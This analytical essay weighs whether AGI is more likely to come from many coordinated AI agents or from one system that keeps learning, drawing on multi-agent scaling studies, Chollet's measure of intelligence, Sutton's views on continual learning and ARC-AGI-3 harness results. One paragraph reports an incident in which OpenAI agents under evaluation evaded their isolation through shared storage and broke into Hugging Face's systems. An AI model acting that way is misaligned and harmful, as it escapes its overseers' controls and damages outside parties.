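Liao and colleagues split the data among the specialists in an earlier equation, but the split is missing from the final ratio. Restoring it puts the specialists slightly behind at a million examples. But the formula also overstates the specialists' error, because it adds up their errors even though each input goes to only one of them. Averaging the errors would divide every ratio in the table by 10.

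The dimensions matter much more. The single learner does badly because the comparison makes it learn over all 100 dimensions, as if it could not discover that each task uses at most five. But the paper's equation 1 gives a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, an error that depends on the task's intrinsic dimension. If the single learner can exploit this structure too, and both sides get the same examples per task and average their errors, the ratio is 1. Under the published formula, a single learner would also need 10¹⁰⁰ examples to reduce its error to 0.1. Real models need far fewer, which suggests that they exploit structure.

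The ratio is also generous in leaving out the effect of sending an input to the wrong specialist. Liao and colleagues estimate this effect separately. For a neural router, the error rate is proportional to √(*K*/*N*ᵣ), where *N*ᵣ is the number of examples the router learned from. Ten specialists and 1,000 examples give about 0.1, again ignoring constants. Routing mistakes also do more damage when the specialists are narrower. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is an ideal number of agents, because adding specialists reduces one source of error and increases the other. As printed, however, both terms rise with *K*, unless a finer division of tasks also lowers *d*ₘₐₓ. The router can also choose only among tasks that already have a specialist, so it is unclear what happens to an unfamiliar task.

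Liao and colleagues also concede that the routing case in their theory corresponds to a "mixture of experts", a design in which one network contains many sub-networks and learns which to use for each input. A single model with internal experts would therefore have the same advantage as a group of agents. The researchers still consider agents more flexible because agents can use tools and reason over many steps, but the error ratio measures neither ability. The mathematics reasonably supports dividing up a problem, but it does not establish that the parts have to be separate agents.

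When agents pass work to one another, the theory adds a factor for how strongly one agent's error affects the final result. The advantage holds only if the arrangement of agents limits this factor, for instance with a check after a long chain of steps. Liao and colleagues blame the frequent failures of existing multi-agent systems on poor arrangements. They may be right, but unless someone can identify a good arrangement before a test, any failure can be blamed on a poor arrangement afterwards.

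### When teams help and when they get in the way

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared arrangements directly. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, and kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same for single agents and teams. Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The five arrangements were:

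- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers a final step joins together without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it;
- a decentralised team, whose members all exchange messages over several rounds of debate;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between members.

The results varied too much between kinds of work to support a general claim for or against teams. The percentages below are changes relative to the single agent's average score, so a fall from 50% to 25% is −50%.

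| Benchmark | Kind of work | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | research by a junior analyst | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information across websites | −35% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench | common business tasks | −11% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line jobs | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repair | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | planning how to make items in Minecraft | −70% | −39.1% |

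The finance tasks resemble the report that Tomašev and his co-authors imagined. The average score rose from 0.349 with a single agent to 0.631 with a centralised team. The single agent had the same tools as the team, so pooling tools cannot explain the gain. It worked through news and filings one after another and did not search widely enough, while the team could investigate several sources at once.

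In PlanCraft, by contrast, dividing the work among agents added unnecessary steps. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe was instantly available and every agent could see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work. Total computation was fixed, so the agents' messages left less of it for reasoning than a single agent would have had.

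How the agents were arranged also mattered. Kim and colleagues estimated that coordination failures multiplied errors in the record of the work by 17.2 for independent agents and by 4.4 for centralised teams, which fits the advice in *Position* to put checks between agents. These multiples are estimates of extra work, though, and the share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

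Extra agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks, but on WorkBench the decentralised team outperformed a single agent that scored 0.629. A statistical model built from these patterns accounted for only about 37% of the variation in new results, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified benchmarks used just 20 tasks each, so a single task could move a score by five percentage points.

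If the 45% tendency holds, teams will become less useful on any given benchmark as models improve, and they will have an advantage mainly on work that is still hard for the best single agent. A patchwork AGI could still emerge, but only while single models had large gaps in their abilities.

A larger group of agents can be less efficient than a smaller one. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that develop web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that number, both total token use and token use per agent rose. The finding covers only token use, not the quality of the applications.

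A more basic limitation is that Kim and colleagues tested each arrangement with one model at a time. A team of near-identical agents can divide up work, but it cannot combine the very different strengths that the patchwork hypothesis depends on.

### Different skills or many copies

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, separates competence from coordination in an economic model of firms. Competence is skill at particular tasks and determines how much each worker produces at a given firm size. Coordination is the ability to work with others and determines how productivity changes as the firm grows.

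In their example, a coder scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing, while a writer has the reverse. The firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, 2/(1/*y*₁ + 1/*y*₂), which gives most weight to the weaker skill. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. The economists call this "mosaic intelligence". It allows a team of people to outperform an AI that scores higher than any of them would alone.

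Copies of one model do not get this benefit, because they share the same weak points. A firm of coders still has a competence of 1.8, however many it employs. This creates a tension in the patchwork hypothesis between coordination and coverage. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in agents that can be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work at cross-purposes, but the more alike the agents are, the fewer gaps they can fill for one another. Different harnesses and tools can make copies less alike, though they do not change the model's weights.

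In the example, output per worker peaks when a firm has 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 members, where *c* is their average coordination score. The best size is 6 for a score of 0.75 and about 16 or 17 for a score of 0.9. It grows without limit as the score approaches 1, and above 1 a larger firm is always more productive per worker. An AI with modest task skills could then take over a large market through sheer numbers. The formula is an illustration, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. They consider current AI "fairly poor at coordinating", partly because of evidence from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

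### The origin of the 10% estimate

In a footnote, Imas and colleagues also report that Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents. They cite a podcast interview from September, *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026).

Brown was discussing only OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* in the newsletter Understanding AI. 许's Chinese account of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, also ties the figure to that problem. The remark therefore doesn't support an estimate for recent breakthroughs in general.

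The remark was also a judgement rather than a measurement. OpenAI used 10,000 agents, which produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of 13 million each. Brown said he had no evidence that the work needed so many agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run the comparison because of the expense. He gave most of the credit to the strength of the underlying model. His opinion still carries some weight, since a researcher who works on multi-agent systems has little reason to play down their contribution.

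In the interview with Patel, Brown described groups of agents as a way to use more computation at once. Models usually give better answers when they reason for longer, but waiting three years for a reply would be impractical. Dividing the reasoning among many agents shortens the wait, but it is less efficient than one long chain of reasoning because no agent has the whole context.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how much work groups of agents lose to duplication and interference. Economists often assume that *n* workers on one project achieve as much as *n*^λ workers would without those losses. Understanding AI reports that Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, a hundred agents would do the work of 10 to 25.

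On this account, groups of agents mainly provide speed, and some of Anthropic's results support this. Understanding AI describes tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in which the largest gain came with the increase from one agent to 10. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

In September 2026, by contrast, researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had ample time and resources, according to Understanding AI. A team also completed one task that the single agent could not. Tomašev and his co-authors propose looking for this kind of sign, an ability that a group has but a member lacks even with a generous budget. The evidence comes from only a handful of tests, though, and their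 definition of AGI requires far more breadth.

### Cooperation as a young technology

Advocates of the many-agent view can reply that most of the negative evidence comes from models that developers had not trained to cooperate. The strongest models tested in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Brown has explained that earlier reasoning models learned to work alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with shared objectives and tools for sending messages.

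An attack in July 2026 suggests that this training has had an effect. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues call this a coordination failure, because the agents acted on false shared beliefs about their test instead of completing the assigned tasks. Understanding AI emphasises that the agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. Both descriptions are fair, since the agents had poor judgement about what to do together but could evidently organise a large joint effort.

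It is therefore too early to treat an eight-agent optimum or a λ of 0.5 as a permanent limit. These estimates may rise as developers learn to train agents together, particularly for long tasks where the agents can check their progress. The Microsoft–Berkeley teams helped most on tasks of this kind.

Better training in cooperation would support some versions of the many-agent view more than others. Training a model to cooperate changes its weights, so part of any improvement in the group is an improvement in each member. OpenAI's agents also share a developer and, in the Navier–Stokes work, a model. A patchwork of agents from different companies would have no such common training. Protocols such as A2A can carry a request from one agent to another, but the receiving agent still has to understand the request, and the sender has to judge whether the answer is right.

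## The view that AGI must be one system that learns for itself

A group of agents can pass a request to the member best suited to it, but this works only if at least one member can handle the request. On the single-learner view, every system assembled from parts has this limit. Tools, loops and extra agents help a system use skills that it or its builders already have, while general intelligence is the ability to acquire skills new to the system.

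Two independent arguments support the view. One is that the people who build an assembled system often supply its intelligence. The other is that today's agents do not really learn as they work, because their weights stay the same.

### Intelligence as the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that a high level of skill is poor evidence of intelligence unless we also know how the system acquired it. He uses the example of chess, which many people in the 1970s believed required the full range of human reasoning. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a machine that played chess and little else. People plan and learn in order to play chess well, but a machine can take short cuts.

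He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across some range of tasks, which he calls its scope. Each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution. Value is the importance that the tester attaches to the task. The other terms are:

- Skill: how well the system performs in test situations after its practice has ended.
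- Priors: the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts to practise.
- Experience: the relevant new information that practice offers. If the system fails to absorb something the first time, it counts again when it comes up again.
- Generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution still missing from the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the practice examples.

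Chollet measures the last three against the length of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. The full formula also lowers the score of a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time.

Suppose the task is a new board game, and the shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. System A's designers have studied the game and built in 900 of those bits. System B starts with 200 bits of useful general knowledge and gets the rest from practice. Both end up playing equally well, so we can set value and skill to 1 for both. A third system, C, starts where B does but learns slowly.

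| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (handed the strategy) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B (learns quickly) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C (learns slowly) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. A scores a tenth as much as B because its designers left it almost nothing to work out. C scores half as much as B because it needed twice as much information in total to reach the same skill.

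A language model's training also counts in the denominator, as priors if the tester treats the finished model as the system, or as experience if the tester treats the training process as the system. But Chollet counts only knowledge relevant to the task, so knowing French barely lowers the score of a model learning the board game.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task, but Chollet hoped for workable approximations. He did not present his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that efficient learning captures the whole intuitive idea of intelligence, but accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence. An employer might also care much more about whether a system can do the work than about how little practice it needed.

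Chollet's account only partly supports the single-learner view, because it requires learning but not a single network or a threshold. He separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. A training process is an intelligent system in this sense, and the frozen network it produces is a skill program. But he also counts an engine that looks at a new puzzle and writes a program to solve it as an intelligent system. A language model in a harness can do that, as Qian and colleagues' builders showed. Chollet also considers general intelligence a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks. He observes that markets, companies and science as an institution fit common definitions of intelligence, though people rarely call them intelligent.

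### Whose intelligence is at work

Chollet imagines an engineer who looks at a question from an IQ test, works out the answer and writes a program that produces it. The program passes, but "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". He compares the program to the ink and paper that record a proof. A programmer named Evans had already done something similar in the 1960s when he wrote ANALOGY, which solved the geometric analogies found in intelligence tests.

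Developers can also produce skill with large amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. However, it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

A harness can hide an engineer's work in the same way. If someone studies a set of tasks and then writes a planning routine, a checklist of common errors and a rule for when to stop, the agent starts with conclusions it did not reach. An improvement in its score may then reflect the engineer's ability more than the agent's. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the harnesses that people had designed had the highest average score.

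Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training systems by trial, error and reward), applies the objection to training too. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he argues that when a network uses what it has learned in new situations, the credit belongs to the researchers who kept trying designs until one worked. His former student Khurram Javed has a similar objection to synthetic data, which developers generate by program when they run short of human examples. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed asks who would produce this data if all the engineers went on holiday. A drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, could learn from its own flights, but to train it on synthetic data, an expert would first have to work out which examples it needed.

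If the objection rules out all outside help, it rules out people too, since they start with priors and learn most of what they know from others. Chollet thinks the most credible list of human priors includes basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space, and he regards such priors as the source of our ability to learn. Patel raised the point about learning from others with Sutton, using an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but considered imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

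Chollet's remedy is to test systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, and to compare systems with similar priors. He designed his ARC puzzles, the latest version of which is ARC-AGI-3, for this purpose. A system can keep its harness under this rule, as long as the harness is finished before the tasks are known. Huang and Yang's proof-checking loop met this condition in the university mathematics competition because they had released their code beforehand. Tuning a harness on questions from the same benchmark violates the rule. The designer's-intelligence objection is therefore a good reason to distrust many scores, but it does not show that a model with a general-purpose harness lacks intelligence of its own.

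### Agents whose weights stay fixed

The argument from continual learning applies even to an agent that nobody has helped, because it can work on a job for days and finish with the same weights it started with. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that "their weights never change" when an interviewer suggested that chat assistants learn by remembering their users.

Sutton and Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. No training can therefore cover everything an agent will meet, such as one client's preferences or the wear in one robot's motors. An agent has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

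In his interview with Patel, Sutton also argued that language models lack a goal in the world, so nothing during normal use shows whether what they said was right. He said they can predict what will happen next when asked, but they do not change if the prediction is wrong. Patel replied that models often notice mistakes in the middle of a mathematics problem and switch to another approach. Sutton did not accept this as learning, because nothing in the model changes as a result.

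Patel thinks models are a better starting point than Sutton does, but he makes his own version of the argument. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) describes the perhaps hundred hours he spent trying to make models useful for his podcast. He rated them 5 out of 10 at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things over time, but he found no way to give a model the same kind of practice.

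Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone by letter. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has also never played. No instructions, however good, would produce a saxophonist this way. Patel thinks that users of language models are in the teacher's position, since they can pass on only written instructions.

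Some examples of the problem are much easier to solve. *Continual Learning*, by chrhenning, describes a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week, but a dated list would fix that. The argument for continual learning is stronger for skills made up of many small adjustments, which are hard to write down, than for facts.

### New training, or more of the same

People who agree that something is missing disagree about how much developers would have to change. The obvious solution is to update the weights after every conversation, but a single example can damage what a network already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers this "totally curable" and has two changes in mind:

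1. Each weight gets its own step size, which controls how far one example can move it, and the network learns these step sizes as it goes. If an example pushes two weights equally hard and their step sizes are 0.1 and 0.0001, the first moves a thousand times as far as the second. With tiny step sizes for most weights, new learning leaves most old knowledge alone.
2. The network keeps adding new units with random weights. Ordinary training has this random variety only at the start and gradually uses it up. In an algorithm called continual backprop, fresh units keep arriving, and training finds out which of them are useful.

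Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop these ideas, and Sutton hopes to combine them in the next couple of years. Javed does not think engineers could simply apply the new algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn while it gains knowledge. He does not object to training on large amounts of text first. His position is less hostile to language models than Sutton's was in 2025, when Sutton argued that they start in the wrong place. Sutton based this partly on his "bitter lesson", that methods which scale with computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

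Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also wants to redesign AI systems. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* quotes his view that today's systems "are all forms of System 1", a psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking. He proposes world models, which learn how an environment behaves so a system can simulate the results of its actions.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott expect a smaller change. Dan Hendrycks, who contributed to the article, is the lead author of a definition of AGI that scores ten abilities. The article reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on only one of the ten, long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott describe using a long context in place of memory as a "capability contortion" that is impractical over weeks or months. But they expect the solution to take one breakthrough comparable to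 the first reasoning models of 2024, and probably not a change as large as the arrival of pretrained transformers. Khoja gave even odds that a model would score above 95% on the whole definition by the end of 2028.

| Who | What is missing | What might supply it | Could it start from today's models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Javed | Learning from experience throughout use | New learning algorithms | No, a model has to learn with them from the start |
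| LeCun | An understanding of how the world behaves | World models | No, the foundation itself has to change |
| Patel | Improvement on the job | Gradual progress on an unsolved problem | Yes |
| Khoja and Hiscott | Long-term memory storage | One breakthrough, perhaps lasting weight updates | Probably |

Other people think current designs may need only more computation, data and refinement. Edward Chang, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, calls this the scaling view. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes close to it in remarks that Khoja and Hiscott quote. He points out that models already learn within the context, and suggests developers could train them to do so better. He also mentions updating the weights while a model reads its context, so he does not rule out a more substantial change.

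In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argues that developers' own behaviour is evidence against forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. He notes that they pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. In his view, this work is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and AGI is not imminent if they won't. But a company can profit from a spreadsheet skill this year even if it expects the skill to be obsolete in three. Practice at many different tasks might also make a model better at learning new ones.

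In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. He expected the ability to arrive gradually. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 introduced but did not perfect, and expected early versions to need another 5 to 10 years of progress. In his follow-up to the Sutton interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that language models will reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas. On that forecast, Sutton could be right about the best way to build a mind but wrong about which kind of system becomes general first.

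### Notes as a substitute for learning

If learning means lasting improvement from experience, an agent that keeps good notes can learn without changing its weights. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the lesson files improved one model's later results but made another's slightly worse.

Patel's experience gives the reply some support. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad and he rewrites them. After about four paragraphs it begins to make good ones, but this understanding disappears when the session ends. A harness could save the rewritten paragraphs and put them into the next session's context, where they might well have the same effect. His complaint is stronger against compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary. In Patel's account, the coding agent Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the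 summary left out the reason for it.

Saving every correction works at first, but after six months the harness has to choose which ones to show the model. Leaving out a relevant one has the same effect as forgetting it. Still, a model can read hundreds of pages very quickly, so notes may be worth much more to it than to a person.

People also depend on outside help. Chollet gives multiplying two 10-digit numbers as an example of a problem that human minds are badly suited to. Paper makes it easy, and nobody concludes that a person who uses it lacks intelligence. In a footnote to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet accepts that outside resources make people more general, though only incrementally. But people learn as they use their tools. An accountant who lost all her files after ten years would still be better at the job than when she started, while an agent that lost its notes would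 be back where it began.

Javed accepts that information can be kept in the context, but thinks the weights still have to change. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it again by watching their feet. It is hard to see how a written note could replace an adjustment that deep, though it is unclear how many office jobs require one.

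Weights are not always frozen in practice, either. Javed counts two models from the coding company Cursor as examples of continual learning because, as he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates the weights in batches. He considers this inefficient because one user cannot teach the model something specific without competing with thousands of others.

A lack of long-term learning also explains only some of the failures of current agents. When an agent fails at an unfamiliar task that a new employee could finish in an afternoon, the employee's advantage does not come from months on the job.

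### Chang's coordination layer

Chang agrees with the critics that language models are not enough for AGI, and he accepts LeCun's description of them as System 1. But he regards them as a necessary base, because deliberate reasoning needs a large store of patterns to work on. What he thinks is missing is a layer around the model that does the work of System 2, the slow and deliberate kind of thinking. It has four levels:

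1. Anchoring uses examples and instructions to bring out the relevant patterns.
2. Verification checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer.
3. Persistence records decisions, reasons and contradictions, and allows the system to return to an earlier state.
4. Governance coordinates several agents and decides when to answer, revise or refuse.

Chang's case for the first level includes a small experiment. He showed models two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, such as 7 − 4 = 11, and then asked for 8 − 3. Every leading model he tested switched from 5 to 11. He explains such switches with a score for each possible rule,

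*S* = *ρ* − *d* − *γ* log *k*,

where *ρ* is how strongly the examples support the rule, *d* is how unstable the model's answers are when the wording changes, *k* is the number of examples and *γ* sets the cost of adding more. The model follows the rule with the higher score.

As an illustration, suppose the ordinary meaning of the minus sign scores 0.5 and *γ* is 0.1. Two examples with *ρ* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2 give the new meaning a score of about 0.63, so the new meaning applies. With 20 examples, *ρ* might rise only to 0.95, and the score would fall to about 0.45, so the ordinary meaning would apply again. Chang calls his theory descriptive rather than predictive.

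Chang's evidence for verification comes from mathematics problems with false hints. GPT-5.1 followed the hint in 11.4% of cases, compared with 4.2% for GPT-4o and none for GPT-3.5. In some failures, the stronger model's reasoning reached the correct answer and identified the hint as wrong, but the model still gave the hint as its answer. Chang added a judge without access to the answers, which made the model try again whenever its reasoning and conclusion disagreed. The errors fell to zero, although the system also rejected 12% of valid hints. Chang reports testing 100 problems, which cannot produce a rate of 11.4% in a single run, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

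The experiment shows that a fixed harness can correct how a model uses knowledge the model already has. Chang's persistence level might also have preserved Patel's improvement to his code, since it would record the reason for the change. Chang thinks memory belongs in this outer layer, not in the model. The objection that the intelligence comes from the designer has limited force here, because a check for contradictions does not contain the answer to any particular problem.

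But Chang accepts that no coordination layer can bring out patterns a model never learned, and that some physical skills require experience with a body. He also lists situations very far from the training data among the limits of his approach. The big world hypothesis is about these cases. His layer could therefore make a language model much more reliable without answering Sutton's argument.

### What would count against the single-learner view

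Patel's example of an AI video editor suggests a fair test. After six months, a human editor would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience. A company could give an agent and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for six months. The agent's weights would stay frozen, its developers would finish the harness before they knew what the job was, and no person would edit its notes.

If the agent improved about as much as the employee from a similar amount of feedback, and could do it again in a different job, that would be strong evidence against the claim that lasting learning requires changes to the weights. Erasing the notes from a copy of the agent would show how much of the improvement depended on them. If the agent improved for a few weeks and then stalled as its notes piled up, while a system with changing weights kept improving, Sutton and Javed would have a much better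 case.

Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could not build up experience. If firms eliminated well over a quarter of those jobs using agents whose weights never changed, continual learning would not be the bottleneck he described, although better models might account for some of the losses.

Chang's prediction about counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened otherwise, makes his position testable. Suppose more scale or more reasoning training, without an outside layer, brought a model's safety score on these questions to within 10 points of its score on questions about what did happen. Chang would then be wrong about where the missing ability has to be, and the result would support people who expect it to appear in the weights.

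None of these results would persuade someone whose definition of AGI requires changing weights, because that view is then not a prediction about what agents can do. An advocate could also respond to a successful agent by treating the model and its notes as one system that learns for itself. Chollet's definition allows this because his intelligent system has a state and a rule for updating it, and the state need not be a network's weights.

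## What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra show

Chollet proposed testing systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers had seen, to avoid crediting them with borrowed intelligence. In September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in his series. Its best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The weights were the same both times, so the comparison is direct evidence about whether capability lies in a model or in the system around it.

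### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, describes their design in *ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win, so the player must learn this by acting.

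The games are turn-based, so fast reactions give no advantage. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they require no knowledge beyond the basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and purposeful agents that Chollet counts as human priors. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered so far.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The public games are easier for both people and machines. The private ones mostly use different rules, so practice on the public set should help less than it would on an ordinary benchmark.

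### How the score works

A player's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)².

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5.

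Suppose a game has five levels and the human figure is 20 actions on each. An agent finishes the first level in 20 actions (100%), the second in 40 (25%) and the third in 100 (4%), then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04) ÷ 15, or 10.8%, although it completed three of the five levels. ARC Prize stops an agent that uses five times the human figure on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%.

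A total of 62.7% is therefore not the share of games the model won. A player would get that score by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human figure. It would score almost the same if it matched the human figure on the levels it finished but failed the last two of five levels in five of every eight games.

The human figure comes from paid members of the public in San Francisco, none of whom had seen the games before. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. (At the launch in March it was the second-best player, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, so scores from that month are not quite comparable with later ones.)

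ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games, a figure that describes people collectively. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

### The case for a minimal harness

ARC Prize worried that with a clever harness, scores would reflect the engineers' skill rather than the model's ability. To show this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. Its official test therefore offered no tools or advice. It told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and asked for one action at a time. ARC Prize held that future AGI systems would not need outside help designed for a particular task.

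The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers built harnesses while working with three public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, compared with 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But TR87 is not among the three games the paper names as the researchers' targets, so this harness apparently did carry over to at least one new game. The experiment is better evidence that gains from a harness vary unpredictably between games than that they never carry over to new ones.

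General tools did not guarantee a good score either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results that developers report themselves on the public games. An adapted version of the general-purpose harness OpenClaw scored 5.2% there in May 2026, even though it supplied memory and could run code. DreamTeam, a system of six agents with fixed roles that together build a working simulation of each game, scored 38.1% that month.

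### What each harness keeps

The two harnesses used for Astra differ in what Wang and colleagues call *C*, the procedure that builds the model's context. Both pass the model's chosen action to the game in the same way.

A reasoning model such as Astra works through a problem in hidden text before it replies. The official harness, which ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness, keeps the model's visible replies but not this hidden reasoning, so each reply has to include anything the model will need later. If the model works out on move 12 that a key rotates a bucket but writes only "press key 3", it may have to work out the rule again on move 13.

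The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it grows too long. The harness contains no information about the games. ARC Prize cannot read the hidden reasoning, because OpenAI returns it in a form that only OpenAI's systems can interpret.

### OpenAI's experiment in July

The adapter grew out of a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. The models before it had barely scored. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded games and reasoning traces and attributed the low scores to the models themselves. The models identified what a key did but not why it mattered, or mistook an unfamiliar game for Tetris or Breakout. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions despite misinterpreting what a click did, then carried the same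 misinterpretation into the second level and failed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) proposed another cause, at least for OpenAI's own models. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol repeatedly had to work out the game from scratch. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 pictures fit within that limit, while some levels take a person 50 moves.

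OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer repeated its analysis before each move. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. Its total score across the public games was almost the same as DreamTeam's, though Sol was a single model with no code tools or division of roles.

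OpenAI ran this comparison on the easier public games and did not publish a score with only one of the settings changed. The result still weakens the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that the format in which models received the games was not limiting them, because Sol's score differed nearly threefold depending on how the harness handled its history.

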